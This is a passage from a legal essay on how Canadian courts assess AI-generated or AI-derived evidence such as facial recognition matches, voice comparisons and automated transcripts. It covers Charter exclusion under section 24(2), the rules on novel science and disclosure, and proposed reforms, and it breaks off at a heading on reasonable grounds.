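The importance of the evidence counts only together with its reliability. Excluding highly reliable evidence that is central to the case may end a prosecution that would probably have reached the right result, but admitting doubtful evidence is more likely to bring the administration of justice into disrepute when it is the whole case against the accused. So a prosecutor who tells the judge that a face match is the Crown's only evidence weakens the argument for admission, unless the Crown can also show that the match is accurate.

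The seriousness of the offence can favour either side. People want courts to decide a murder charge on all the evidence. They also need a justice system that is above reproach, particularly when the accused faces a long sentence. The majority in Grant warned judges not to let short-term demands for a conviction override that concern. In Harrison, the cocaine case, the Supreme Court adopted an Ontario judge's warning that letting seriousness and reliability overwhelm the analysis would deny Charter protection to people accused of serious crimes and amount to saying that "the ends justify the means".

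Judges differ on this in gun cases. Law360 Canada reports that the trial judge in *R. v. Hosang* (2026) relied partly on the seriousness of the firearm offence in admitting a gun, and that Ontario's appeal court upheld the result after its own analysis. Later that year, in *R. v. T.G.* (2026), a majority of the same court excluded a loaded handgun and said that the Charter has no "firearms exception".

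### A poor match and a real gun

The arrest in T.G. is the closest human equivalent to a mistaken face match. *Successful acquittal on appeal attributed in part to overly hasty police action* (Hill, 2026) reports that police had a warrant for L.G., a young man whom they linked to guns and drug trafficking. Near the target house, they saw his brother, T.G., get out of a car carrying a satchel and mistook him for L.G. T.G.'s height, complexion and facial hair did not match L.G.'s, and the officers did not check for L.G.'s distinctive tattoo. They arrested T.G. and found a gun, crack cocaine and cash.

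All three appeal judges agreed that the arrest was unlawful, and nobody questioned the gun's reliability as evidence. The majority considered the mistaken identification under the first two lines of inquiry. It found that the officers had effectively "shut their eyes" to signs that they had the wrong man, and had handcuffed and strip-searched someone they had no grounds to arrest. It excluded the evidence and acquitted him. Justice Pomerance dissented because she thought the officers had acted in good faith and had come close to having proper grounds. The Crown has appealed, and according to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary in *His Majesty the King v. T.G* (2026), the appeal concerns only section 24(2).

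A judge should analyse a poor computer match the same way. The table separates the reliability of the AI output from that of the tendered evidence.

| | The tendered evidence is reliable | The tendered evidence is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI output is reliable** | A correct face match leads police to a man with a gun. The third line favours admission. | A correct match leads police to the right man, but they pressure him into a false account of what he did. The third line favours exclusion, and the good match does not help. |
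| **The AI output is unreliable** | A poor match leads police to a man with a gun. The third line still favours admission, and the poor match counts in the first two lines. | The Crown tenders an automated transcript containing words that nobody spoke. The third line gives the Crown little or no help. |

The third line depends on whether the tendered evidence is reliable. The reliability of a lead matters earlier in the analysis. If officers had no other basis for an arrest, a weak match helps to show that they breached section 9. Their conduct is more serious if they knew the match was weak and did nothing to check it. The impact on the accused may also be greater, because police took away his liberty for no good reason. Arresting the wrong person can still be lawful, as Alberta's appeal court held in *R. v. Araya* (2025), a ruling excerpted in *Le fait qu'un policier se trompe sur l'identité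 de la personne arrêtée* (2025).

Finding a gun does not show that the match was right. T.G. had a gun, but he was not L.G. A judge who infers the software's accuracy from a successful search will overestimate it, because the court sees only the cases in which police found something. The majority in Grant observed that many Charter breaches never reach a judge because they produced no evidence and no charge. A program that sends officers to search forty people might produce one gun and one prosecution, and the other thirty-nine searches would not appear in the trial record unless the defence obtained the logs.

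### When the Crown tenders the output itself

If the Crown tenders an AI output as evidence, the AI's error rate matters directly because the output is the evidence whose reliability is being assessed.

Breath testing is an example of how Canadian law handles a machine's output when a conviction may depend on it. *Criminal Code* amendments from 2018 let prosecutors rely on a breath result as conclusive proof of a driver's blood alcohol level. But as Canadian Lawyer's *SCC outlines proof prosecutors need to rely on breath test results* explains, the Crown must first prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the result is reliable, which includes showing that the machine passed a calibration check. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary of *R. v. Rousselle* (2025), a machine passes if its result is within 10% of a known value.

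Parliament has set no such conditions for transcription or face-matching software. A judge therefore needs evidence of how the system performs on material like that in the case, because error rates vary with lighting, background noise and accent. A vendor's average from clear studio recordings is a poor guide to accuracy on a muffled call from a moving car. If the error rate is unknown, the judge should not treat the third line as strongly favouring admission. Although the accused bears the overall burden of showing disrepute, a lack of information about a program is not evidence that it works.

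A transcript is easier to check than a face match. In Fox, the Crown had both a recording and a verbatim transcript, and the court called the evidence reliable. If an automated transcript is full of mistakes but the recording survives, the Crown can tender the recording and the judge can assess its reliability without relying on the software. If the police kept only the transcript, its errors matter much more. Jurors can compare two photographs themselves, but this doesn't tell them how often the program picks the wrong person.

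### Weighing the three lines together

In *R. v. Lafrance* (2022), the Supreme Court excluded a confession in a murder case and held that judges must add the weight of the first two lines together and balance the total against the third. Judges therefore don't exclude evidence simply because two of the three lines favour exclusion, but two moderate reasons for exclusion can together outweigh a strong interest in a trial when neither would alone.

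In Le, the backyard case, the Supreme Court said that the third line is most important when only one of the first two favours exclusion. If both make a strong case for exclusion, the third will "rarely, if ever" tip the balance towards admission. In Lafrance, the Court used the slightly milder "seldom". Neither wording is an absolute rule, and the third line can still decide cases in which the breaches were less serious.

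Reliability helped tip the balance toward admitting the evidence in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. McColman* (2023). Ontario police followed a man on an all-terrain vehicle onto a private driveway to check whether he was sober, which they had no power to do there. The court found that the seriousness of the breach slightly favoured exclusion and that its impact moderately favoured it. Canadian Lawyer's *Third prong of s. 24(2) test tipped scale toward evidence's inclusion* reports that the third line of inquiry outweighed the first two combined, because the breath results were reliable and crucial and society has a vital interest in combatting drunk driving. The court unanimously restored the conviction.

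Fox had the opposite result. Seven judges excluded the recording, although the third line strongly favoured admission there too, since the recording was accurate and made up most of the Crown's case. The court found the impact on Fox only moderate, partly because the police system recorded calls automatically and the police would have had the call anyway. The difference was the conduct of the monitoring team. The monitor had signed a confirmation that she had read the authorisation, but she kept listening after Fox mentioned someone's "one call to a lawyer", and nobody told her afterwards that she had done anything wrong.

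Justices O'Bonsawin and Rowe would have admitted the recording because they thought the monitor's mistake was inadvertent and isolated, and that public confidence would suffer if a lawyer accused of obstructing justice avoided a trial on the evidence. The two sides agreed on the law and nearly all the facts, so the weighing rule limits a judge's choices but can leave more than one answer open.

### R v Gauthier

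In *R. v. Gauthier* (2026), the Ontario computer case, the appeal court excluded evidence that seems to have been accurate and that proved a serious crime. According to Carolino, an American child-protection organisation told police in Waterloo that someone had uploaded an illegal image from an internet address in Cambridge. In February 2017 officers spent about six hours searching Gauthier's home under a warrant and found an image on one of his devices. They detained and questioned him and his partner without properly telling them of their right to a lawyer. Police later found more material on two of the seized devices. Weeks afterwards they arrested Gauthier and strip-searched him as a matter of routine.

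The trial judge excluded his statements but admitted the computer evidence, and convicted him. The appeal court redid the section 24(2) analysis because she had left the strip search out of her assessment. It found that the breaches were serious, showed "a complete lack of understanding of long-established constitutional standards", and had a significant impact. It excluded the computer evidence and entered acquittals on every count.

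On Carolino's account, the court excluded the files because of the police conduct and its effect on Gauthier. It did not find the files unreliable or create a new rule about reliability. It excluded them even though the breaches had not helped police find them. The court said that a search under a valid warrant has no causal connection to a failure to explain the right to counsel, and that a strip search weeks later could not have led police to evidence they already had.

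The ruling matters for AI because automated scanning can produce tips like the one in Gauthier, and software can sort the files that police seize. If a program had correctly classified every image on his devices, the Crown's evidence would have been easier to organise and perhaps more complete, but the failure to explain his rights would have been no less serious. The court did not have to decide whether police breached section 8 by receiving and using the internet address.

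### Does the test reward accurate surveillance?

Some people find it perverse that the third line can make evidence from closer surveillance easier to admit. Suppose two police forces each track a suspect's car for a month without the required warrant. One uses cheap cameras that misread one plate in ten, and the other uses a system that misreads one in a thousand. The second force has watched its suspect more closely, but its evidence is easier to admit because it is more reliable. These critics think the law gives police an incentive to buy the most powerful surveillance they can afford.

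Greater accuracy arguably also increases the impact of the breach. An almost perfect record of a month's journeys reveals far more about the driver than the crude beeper in Wise did. The judge should count that exposure in favour of exclusion, even when crediting the Crown with the system's precision.

Accuracy rarely outweighs a grave breach. The majority in Grant rejected the old view that reliable evidence is admissible however the police obtained it, because section 24(2) requires judges to consider all the circumstances. The cocaine in Harrison and the recording in Fox were both reliable evidence. Once evidence is plainly reliable, further reliability adds little to the case for admitting it, and the third line of inquiry rarely prevails when the first two strongly favour exclusion.

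The objection has some force because accuracy can still decide less serious cases like McColman. But if judges ignored accuracy, they would treat a record that places the wrong driver at a murder scene the same as one that is almost certainly right. The better protection against powerful surveillance is for judges to take its effect on privacy seriously and for Parliament to decide when police may use it.

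### Too much weight on truth, or too little?

Lawyers have disagreed since Grant about how much the search for truth should count. In *Section 24(2): Does the Truth Cost Too Much?*, Matthew Pearn, then a law student in New Brunswick, argued that the ruling "tips the balance too far in favour of truth over justice". He accepted that the old Stillman rule was too rigid because it treated even trivial compulsion as a bar to evidence, but he objected that the court's new test no longer required judges to ask directly whether the trial was fair. He also doubted that the first line of inquiry would restrain the police, because courts usually presume that officers act in good faith.

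Pearn relied on the history of the provision. In 1968, Ontario police questioned John Wray about a killing for nine hours while keeping him from his lawyer. He confessed and led them to a rifle in a swamp. The trial judge excluded both the confession and the rifle, but in *R. v. Wray* (1971) the Supreme Court held that a judge had no power to exclude such strong evidence merely because admitting it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute. Pearn argued that the Charter's drafters wrote section 24(2) to reverse that outcome, and that *Grant* had made it possible again to admit evidence like the rifle.

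Pearn also quoted Samuel Freedman, a former Chief Justice of Manitoba, who wrote of the law: "We place a ceiling price on truth." The opposing tradition is much older. The English reformer Jeremy Bentham called the exclusion of evidence "an extreme and a most disastrous remedy" because it led courts to wrong decisions. Paciocco took a middle position in *Evidence About Guilt*, an essay written before Grant. He argued that decisions about admitting evidence should aim to establish the truth, but that this requires balancing society's interests against those of the accused. More recently, the dissenting judges in Fox and T.G. argued for giving the truth more weight than the majorities did.

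Kent Roach's 2009 editorial, *The Future of Exclusion of Evidence after Grant and Bjelland*, suggested that the wording of the test might matter less than the attitudes of the judges applying it. Roach compared Grant with *R. v. Bjelland* (2009), in which the Supreme Court divided four to three over whether to exclude two witnesses' testimony because the Crown had disclosed their evidence late. The majority gave the search for truth more priority than the minority, which warned that it could sacrifice too much. Roach also noted that reasonable people might find the traffic stop in Harrison less troubling than three officers confronting a Black teenager in Grant, although the court excluded the evidence only in Harrison.

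The recent cases don't support the fear that reliability would overwhelm every other factor, since Fox, T.G. and Gauthier all excluded reliable evidence in 2026. However, a few appeal rulings cannot show how often trial judges admit such evidence, and McColman, Singer and Hosang all favoured the Crown. Pearn's concern is strongest for leads, because police can deliberately breach a right to get information they know they can't use in court, then tender the physical evidence it leads to. The majority in Grant anticipated this tactic and told judges to exclude the resulting evidence when they have reason to believe police abused their power in this way.

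Police could run an unlawful face search knowing that no judge would admit the match, then rely on the gun or jacket it led them to. Physical evidence is almost always reliable, so the third line of the Grant test would favour the Crown in nearly every such case. The more weight judges give that line, the more serious a breach must be before they exclude the evidence.

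## Unreliable AI evidence where no right was breached

Police can obtain unreliable evidence without breaking any rules. Suppose a restaurant owner records an extortion call and gives the recording to detectives. They use a program that picks the wrong speaker one time in five to compare the caller's voice with a lawfully recorded interview of a suspect, Petrie. The owner acted on her own, and Petrie knew that police were recording him. Unless a court holds that the comparison was itself a search, Petrie has no breach to rely on and cannot have the evidence excluded under section 24(2).

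The Charter does not guarantee that investigators will use accurate tools, and a judge reaches the third line of inquiry, where reliability counts, only after finding a breach. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Paper 5 Systemic Oversight* (2025) lists the limited application of section 8 among the weaknesses of criminal law as a check on AI. Petrie's lawyer has to argue instead that the voice comparison is inadmissible under the law of evidence.

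### Expert evidence and novel science

The basic rule on expert witnesses comes from *R. v. Mohan* (1994). A pediatrician accused of sexually assaulting four young patients wanted a psychiatrist to testify that the offender probably belonged to a small group of abnormal people, and that the pediatrician did not. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's refusal to hear this. Expert opinion must be relevant, necessary to help the judge or jury, given by a properly qualified expert, and not barred by another rule. Judges should also scrutinize novel scientific theories or techniques especially closely to see whether they meet a basic threshold of reliability.

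In *R. v. J.-L.J.* (2000), the Supreme Court explained how to apply that scrutiny. The accused, on trial for sexual offences against two small boys, wanted a psychiatrist to testify that he did not fit the profile of such an offender, based partly on measurements of his physical arousal. The Court borrowed four questions from American law: whether the technique can be and has been tested, whether other specialists have reviewed and published work on it, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether specialists generally accept it. The psychiatrist's method missed about half of known offenders, so a normal result proved little, and the Court agreed with the trial judge that the jury should not hear his testimony.

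These questions apply to the voice program, and a vendor's claim of 99% accuracy doesn't settle any of them unless somebody has tested the program on recordings like the extortion call. Neubauer and Thompson note that courts have already applied the novel-science rule to automated voice comparison. The rule also binds the defence, as it did in J.-L.J., so if Petrie buys a rival program that clears him, he has to prove that it works.

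The Crown might try to avoid the rule by calling no expert. *R. v. Trochym* (2007) makes that harder. A murder victim's neighbour, after police had her hypnotised, remembered seeing the accused leave the victim's apartment on a day that fitted the Crown's theory. She was an ordinary witness, but the majority still applied the test for novel science because a technique had shaped her testimony. It held that testimony about matters covered under hypnosis is presumptively inadmissible. Software that sharpens a blurry video also changes evidence before an ordinary witness presents it. *AI Evidence in Criminal Justice* (Fritsch, 2025) describes a 2024 murder trial in Washington State in which the judge refused to admit an AI-enhanced video after finding that the system had added detail that was not in the original.

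Canadian courts had admitted hypnotically refreshed testimony for years before Trochym, and the majority said that judges may re-examine a technique when its scientific basis comes into doubt. This matters for programs that vendors update several times a year, because a 2025 ruling that version 3 was reliable is a weak reason to admit the output of version 5. The majority also accepted that well-established science needs no special hearing, so the Crown will argue that face or voice comparison has become routine. But police may well use a program every day before anyone has measured its errors on poor recordings.

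In *White Burgess Langille Inman v. Abbott and Haliburton Co.* (2015), a negligence suit against a firm of accountants, the Supreme Court arranged these requirements in two stages. The party calling the expert first shows that the evidence meets the Mohan conditions and, for novel science, the reliability threshold. The judge then weighs the benefits of the evidence against its risks, such as confusing the jury or taking up too much time. The expert must also be able and willing to testify fairly and impartially. The person who knows a program best often works for the company that sells it. Employment by a party does not usually disqualify a witness, though the Court was more concerned about a direct financial interest in the outcome. A vendor's engineer gains nothing directly from Petrie's conviction, but her company would suffer if a judge called its product unreliable, and the defence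 can raise that at either stage.

Courts may still disagree about whether an AI output is expert evidence. A prosecutor could present it as a plain reading, like a temperature on a thermometer. In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, addressed the point in guidance on digital evidence. The guidance includes checklists for different kinds of AI evidence, according to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026). *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that when a party openly relies on AI, the guidance suggests judges reason as they would about an expert. They would ask about acceptance in the field, error rates, human oversight and whether the witness can explain how the AI affected the result. The guidance isn't binding, but defence counsel can cite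 it to argue that an AI output should be assessed like expert evidence.

### Authenticating an electronic document

The Canada Evidence Act has rules for electronic documents, a term broad enough to cover most AI outputs. Section 31.1 requires the party tendering a document to offer evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what that party says it is. This threshold is low, and an officer could probably meet it for Petrie's voice report by testifying that he ran the program and printed the page.

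The Act also deals with the "best evidence" rule, which traditionally required an original document. Since a computer file has no original in the old sense, section 31.2 lets a party satisfy the rule by proving the integrity of the system that recorded or stored the file. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, section 31.3 presumes integrity in certain situations, such as where evidence shows that the computer was operating properly at the time.

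A program can operate properly and still give a wrong answer. For example, a voice model that mistakes one man for another one time in five may be running as designed. Participants in an August 2025 roundtable, including judges, prosecutors, police and defence lawyers, worried that courts would extend the presumption for routine records to AI outputs and never test their accuracy, according to Fritsch's summary for the Law Commission of Ontario. Neubauer and Thompson raise a similar concern about business records, which courts trust because people make them in the ordinary course of work.

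Parts of the Act already limit this danger. Under section 31.7, the electronic-document rules affect only authentication and best evidence, so a party who satisfies them must still meet every other rule of admissibility. Section 30 admits business records but does not cover records made in the course of an investigation, so a police force cannot get a voice report before the jury just by filing one after every case. A bank's automated fraud score is a harder case, because the bank may generate such scores every day for its own purposes.

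### The residual discretion

A judge may exclude otherwise admissible Crown evidence if its prejudicial effect outweighs its value as proof. In *R. v. Wray* (1971), the Supreme Court confined this power to gravely prejudicial evidence of trifling weight, but later cases widened it. In *R. v. Seaboyer* (1991), the Court held that judges may exclude defence evidence only if the prejudice substantially outweighs the value, because an innocent person must be able to mount a defence.

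Prejudice here means the danger that jurors will misuse evidence or give it more weight than it deserves. Evidence is not prejudicial merely because it helps to convict. A score of "97.3% similarity" may well be prejudicial, since a juror could easily read it as a 97.3% chance that Petrie made the call. In guidance reported by Lee, the Canadian Judicial Council warns that technology can seem more precise than it is and suggests that judges consider instructing the jury on its limits or restricting how the parties use it.

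The discretion has weaknesses as a protection against bad software. The party seeking exclusion normally has to persuade the judge, and Petrie cannot easily show that a result has little value without knowing how often the program is wrong. Judges also tend to think that a warning will deal with the problem. Most Canadian criminal trials have no jury, so the Crown can argue that there is nobody to mislead, although nothing suggests that an impressive number cannot mislead a judge.

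### When unfairness becomes a breach

Unreliable evidence does not by itself make a trial unfair under the Charter. In *R. v. Buric* (1996), Ontario's appeal court held that the trial judge was wrong to exclude a witness's testimony on the ground that police had contaminated it, because the jury could assess its reliability. The Supreme Court agreed the following year. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a case closer to AI, a Métis prisoner challenged the psychological and risk-assessment tools the prison service used on him. The Supreme Court held that the service had broken its governing statute by failing to check whether the tools worked for Indigenous offenders, but rejected his section 7 claim.

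Petrie has a better argument if he cannot test the evidence. Section 7 protects the right to make full answer and defence, and section 11(d) guarantees a fair hearing. If the Crown tells the jury that a program identified his voice, but the vendor refuses to reveal the program's error rate and no expert can run the same version, Petrie cannot meaningfully challenge part of the case against him, and his complaint is about what happens at trial. Opacity alone will rarely be enough, because an expert who cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer may still be able to measure how often it is right, and that may be all the defence needs.

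Section 24(2) fits this complaint poorly because police obtained the voice report lawfully and the unfairness arose later. The accused therefore usually applies under section 24(1), which lets a court grant any remedy it considers "appropriate and just in the circumstances". In *R. v. Harrer* (1995), which concerned statements made to American officers, members of the Supreme Court accepted that a judge can exclude evidence to keep a trial fair even when no Charter breach produced it.

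Exclusion under section 24(1) is hard to get, however. In Bjelland, the majority held that a judge should exclude late-disclosed evidence only if no lesser remedy would keep the trial fair, or if exclusion is necessary to protect the integrity of the justice system. The trial judge had excluded the testimony of two alleged accomplices without considering whether an adjournment and a disclosure order would be enough, and the accused faced a new trial. Petrie would probably first get an order to produce the program's test results, then more time for an expert to study them. He has a strong case for exclusion only if the results never arrive. A judge may stay a prosecution only in the clearest of cases.

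Under section 24(2), Petrie would therefore have to show disrepute, but not that no milder remedy could work. Under section 24(1), he does not have to connect the evidence to a breach by the police, but he has to explain why an adjournment would not solve the problem.

### Who has to prove what

The choice of rule matters most when only the vendor knows the error rate. The usual standard in the table is the balance of probabilities, except for the residual discretion, which calls for a weighing exercise.

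| Rule | Who must prove what | If nobody in court knows the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Section 8** | The accused proves that police intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Crown must then justify a search without a warrant. If there was a warrant, the accused must show that it was invalid. | It has almost no bearing on whether there was a search, but may matter to whether the search was reasonable. |
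| **Section 24(2)** | The accused proves a breach, a link to the evidence and disrepute. | It matters only after the judge has found a breach. The third line then gives the Crown less help. |
| **Novel science** | The party tendering the evidence proves that the technique is reliable enough. | The judge should usually keep the evidence out. |
| **Residual discretion** | The party opposing the evidence, usually the accused, shows that prejudice outweighs value as proof. | The evidence may well go in, perhaps with a warning to the jury. |

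Suppose the vendor's contract forbids the police to reveal its test results. If the judge treats the voice comparison as novel science, the Crown loses because it cannot prove reliability. If the judge treats it as an ordinary electronic document, the Crown only has to show that the printout came from the program, and Petrie then has to persuade the judge that the unknown error rate makes it more prejudicial than useful. Because the classification alone changes what each side must prove, defence counsel should ask for a novel-science hearing before trial and a ruling on classification before anyone argues about weight.

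None of this helps if the comparison was only a lead. Detectives might use the result to learn Petrie's name, watch him for a week and see him collect the extortion money. The Crown would tender their observations without mentioning the program, so the novel-science rule would not apply to it, because that rule covers only what a party puts before the court. The error rate would matter only if police relied on the result for an arrest or a warrant.

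### Disclosure of versions, settings and test data

An accused can use these rules only if he knows that police used AI. In *R. v. Stinchcombe* (1991), the accused was a lawyer whose former secretary had given testimony that helped him. The Crown later interviewed her and refused to show the defence what she said. The Supreme Court held that the Crown must disclose all relevant information in its possession, whether it helps or hurts the prosecution, unless a privilege or similar limit applies. The police must pass the results of their investigation to the Crown.

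This duty clearly covers a record of how officers ran the voice program. The record should include the recordings they entered, the exact version of the model, the settings, the time of the search and every result, even names other than Petrie's. The version and settings matter because a program may need a score of 0.80 to report a match at one setting and 0.60 at another. For AI-drafted police reports, Wyman & Williamson, an Alberta defence firm, gives a similar list that includes audit logs, revision histories and documents explaining how the software works.

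Test data is more contentious. In *R. v. Gubbins* (2018), drivers accused of impaired-driving offences sought maintenance records for the machines that had tested their breath. A Supreme Court majority held that these records were not part of the investigation's results, even where a police force held them. The drivers had to apply for them as third-party records under *R. v. O'Connor* (1995) and show that they were likely to be relevant, which they had failed to do. The Crown will argue that a voice program's validation studies are the same kind of background record.

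Gubbins is a weaker precedent than it looks. The Court relied on expert evidence that the records of each test, including the machine's built-in checks, were enough to show whether a breath machine had malfunctioned. Parliament had approved those machines through a legal process informed by scientific advice. A voice program has no comparable approval, and no one can tell from a single result whether it is right. Validation data may be the only evidence of whether the result is reliable, so the defence has a good argument that the data is obviously relevant and that the Crown should disclose whatever police hold.

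Getting documents that only the vendor holds usually requires a third-party application, and a vendor abroad may ignore a Canadian subpoena. Vendors will also claim trade secrets, but a judge can limit who sees the material. Source code is the most disputed, but Petrie's expert would probably learn more from test results on comparable recordings.

Another problem is that a vendor may replace a model before trial. Under *R. v. La* (1997), the Crown must explain the loss of evidence it should have kept, and a loss through unacceptable negligence breaches section 7. A police force that knows a trial is coming should at least save its search record and ask the vendor to preserve the version it used. It remains open whether a private vendor's failure to preserve that version counts against the state.

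In practice, defence lawyers may not learn enough even to make a request. Defence counsel at the Toronto roundtable described bail hearings where they had 10 to 15 minutes to read the disclosure, and some of it came with a vague notice that AI "may have been used" to prepare it. They also pointed out that the officer who swears a warrant application may not know that a colleague's tip began with an AI tool. Disclosure rules cannot require officers to reveal what they do not know, so police forces need records that track a lead from one unit to the next. The sparse record in Kawall shows how much can depend on whether counsel pursues these questions at trial.

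### Whether the existing rules are enough

Some lawyers think judges can deal with unreliable AI evidence under existing law. Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes* reports the Toronto Lawyers Association's view that people doctored photographs and videos long before AI, and that the law already makes parties show that such evidence is authentic. The association was discussing civil cases, but Neubauer and Thompson describe academics who say much the same about criminal ones. On this view, lawyers and judges need to learn more about AI and call experts when necessary, and most objections about reliability should affect the weight of evidence, not its admissibility.

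J.-L.J. and Trochym support the claim that the common law can adapt. But the strict rule depends on somebody recognising a technique as novel and having the money to contest it. An accused on a legal aid budget may have no warning and no expert, and once a few judges have admitted a program's output without argument, the technique starts to look established.

Several roundtable participants therefore wanted criminal courts to treat AI evidence as presumptively inadmissible until the party offering it proves that it is valid and reliable. They drew on rules a committee proposed for Ontario's civil courts in July 2025, which would require a party relying on AI evidence to identify the software and its training data and show that the software produces valid and reliable results. In its submission on that proposal, the Law Commission of Ontario (2025) called the amendments an important foundation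 for equivalent criminal rules.

J.-L.J. already puts the burden on the party tendering novel science, so the proposal is a smaller change than it may first appear. Mainly, it would stop judges from admitting an untested output and treating its weaknesses as a question of weight. The presumption would also still apply once a tool was no longer novel. Unless the rule exempted simple tools, every licence-plate reading would require a hearing. Participants discussed certifying systems in advance, as the law does for breath-testing machines, though there is no single accepted standard for testing AI. They also considered lighter burdens for accused people. Without such an allowance, the presumption could exclude a recording that an innocent person had enhanced with AI to support an alibi.

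American federal judges are considering a narrower rule. Howard observes in *AI in the Courtroom* that the existing federal rules do not specifically address AI-generated analysis. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, but a party might avoid it by offering a machine's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a human witness gave it. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Critics have argued that it might encourage parties to do without experts. As of the start of December 2026, the rule still needed Supreme Court approval and a period of congressional review, so on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December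 2027. Canadian judges could reach much the same result today by reading Trochym broadly.

A third group wants legislation first because it thinks courts make poor regulators. Besides complaining about delay, Neubauer and Thompson argue that courts have limited power over the police forces, hospitals and agencies whose AI outputs reach them, and that judges decide only the disputes that parties bring. The roundtable heard that the Crown's greater resources also affect which disputes get argued. The Commission has made this case since at least 2021, when it called for statutory changes on software that analyses DNA mixtures, as Law Times' *‘Urgent and comprehensive action’ needed on use of probabilistic genotyping* reports.

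The Law Commission of Ontario released its final report, *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), on October 22 after consultations that reached more than 1,400 people, according to CBA National Magazine's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). The report's 29 recommendations include provincial legislation, a public registry of AI systems and a dedicated supervisory body. Recommendations 21 to 24 call for dedicated rules on evidence that AI has created or enhanced, according to the Commission's *Project Overview*.

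Ontario cannot write those rules alone, because criminal evidence falls under federal jurisdiction. *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) reports that the Commission therefore proposes a joint federal-provincial committee to recommend basic safeguards. The Commission also wants more money for Legal Aid Ontario, including a centre that would train lawyers and support test cases. A committee can also take years. Legal aid funding may do more for someone like Petrie in the meantime, because the novel-science rule already favours him if he can afford to invoke it.

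The case for legislation is strongest where police use AI only to generate leads. Halton Regional Police, west of Toronto, told a policing conference in December 2025 that facial recognition produces leads, not evidence for court, and the force itself asked for binding guardrails, such as legislation. A rule that makes unvalidated AI evidence inadmissible will never apply to a tool that police use only for leads. A statute could require testing before a force may use the tool, and a public registry would tell defence lawyers which tools to ask about.

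## Facial recognition matches and the arrest of the wrong person

The accuracy of a face match can decide a case even when police use it only as a lead and the jury never hears of it. If police arrest someone because of the match and find a gun, the accused will ask the court to exclude the gun, arguing that police breached section 9 because the match did not justify the arrest.

### How a face search works

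An analyst starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, often from a security camera. The software finds the face, corrects for tilt and size, and uses a neural network to convert it into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on millions of labelled photographs until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. The individual numbers do not stand for features such as the width of a nose, so an analyst cannot read a template to find out why two faces matched.

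The software already holds a template for every face in the gallery. It compares the probe's template with each one and gives each pair a similarity score. The police or the vendor then choose what it returns. If they set a threshold, the software returns every face that scores above it, which may be none. If they ask for a ranked list, it returns the closest ten or fifty faces, however poor the resemblance. A search can therefore produce a top candidate even when the culprit is not in the gallery. Finally, a person looks at the candidates and decides whether any is worth pursuing.

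A similarity score is easy to mistake for a probability. *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) reports on Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber whom police arrested on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's. An officer had pasted "Similarity: 93%" into an email that called the result a match. As Dillon's lawyers point out in a proposed new version of his lawsuit, a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same man. The score measures how close two templates are on a scale that the vendor designed, so a 93 from one program could be weaker evidence than an 80 from another.

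### How often the programs are wrong

A facial recognition program can miss the right person or match the wrong one. Lowering the match threshold catches more culprits but also flags more strangers, so a court can learn very little from a vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" without knowing the threshold.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, tests facial recognition programs that vendors submit to it. In its tests from around 2020, one leading program had an error rate of 0.1% on good mugshots and 9.3% on pictures taken in uncontrolled conditions. A camera above a shop door records faces from a steep angle, often in bad light, and may store the video at low resolution. The probe in Dillon's case was even worse, because a police sergeant had used his phone to photograph the footage as it played on a computer screen.

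NIST also found in 2019 that many programs made more false matches with some groups than with others. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, summarizes NIST's result as false matches being 10 to 100 times more common for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. That range came from comparing one picture with another, and the gap varied widely between programs. Some of the most accurate programs showed little difference between groups when searching a whole gallery.

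Developers have improved their programs since then, so a defence lawyer who quotes the 2019 range as a current product's error rate will probably lose the point. The Crown has a similar problem if it relies on a vendor's latest score from clean mugshots, or on a score that is not broken down by group.

### What a match is worth

Even a good program can return mostly wrong people, because it compares the probe with so many faces. Four quantities determine the result: the chance *p* that the culprit is in the gallery, the hit rate *h* (how often the program returns the culprit when he is there), the number of people in the gallery *N*, and the false match rate *f* for each comparison. The expected share of returned candidates who are the right person is

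p·h / (p·h + N·f)

N·f is the average number of wrong people returned per search. With a gallery of 100,000 and a false match rate of one in a million, it is 0.1. If the culprit is in the gallery half the time and the hit rate is 90%, then 1,000 searches will return about 450 culprits and 100 strangers, so about 82% of the people returned will be culprits. The table shows what happens when the conditions change, using illustrative figures that do not describe any real product.

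| Illustrative conditions | Right people per 1,000 searches | Wrong people per 1,000 searches | Share who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image: p = 0.5, h = 0.9, N·f = 0.1 | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| Culprit unlikely to be in the gallery: p = 0.1, h = 0.9, N·f = 0.1 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Gallery ten times larger: p = 0.5, h = 0.9, N·f = 1 | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| Blurred image and more false matches: p = 0.5, h = 0.5, N·f = 1 | 250 | 1,000 | 20% |

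The program is as accurate in the second and third rows as in the first. A tenfold rise in false matches for the suspect's demographic group would weaken a match as much as a tenfold larger gallery, if the rise affected comparisons across the whole gallery. A police force that merges its mugshots with those of neighbouring forces may solve more crimes, but each match will therefore be weaker evidence unless the force also raises the match threshold.

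The chance that a candidate is the right person is easier to estimate when the list is long. In Kawall, the Ontario appeal about whether a face photographed in public keeps any privacy, the program returned 193 candidates. If each was a different person, at most one could be the attacker, so the average chance for a candidate was at most about half a percent before anyone looked at the pictures.

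### Reasonable grounds

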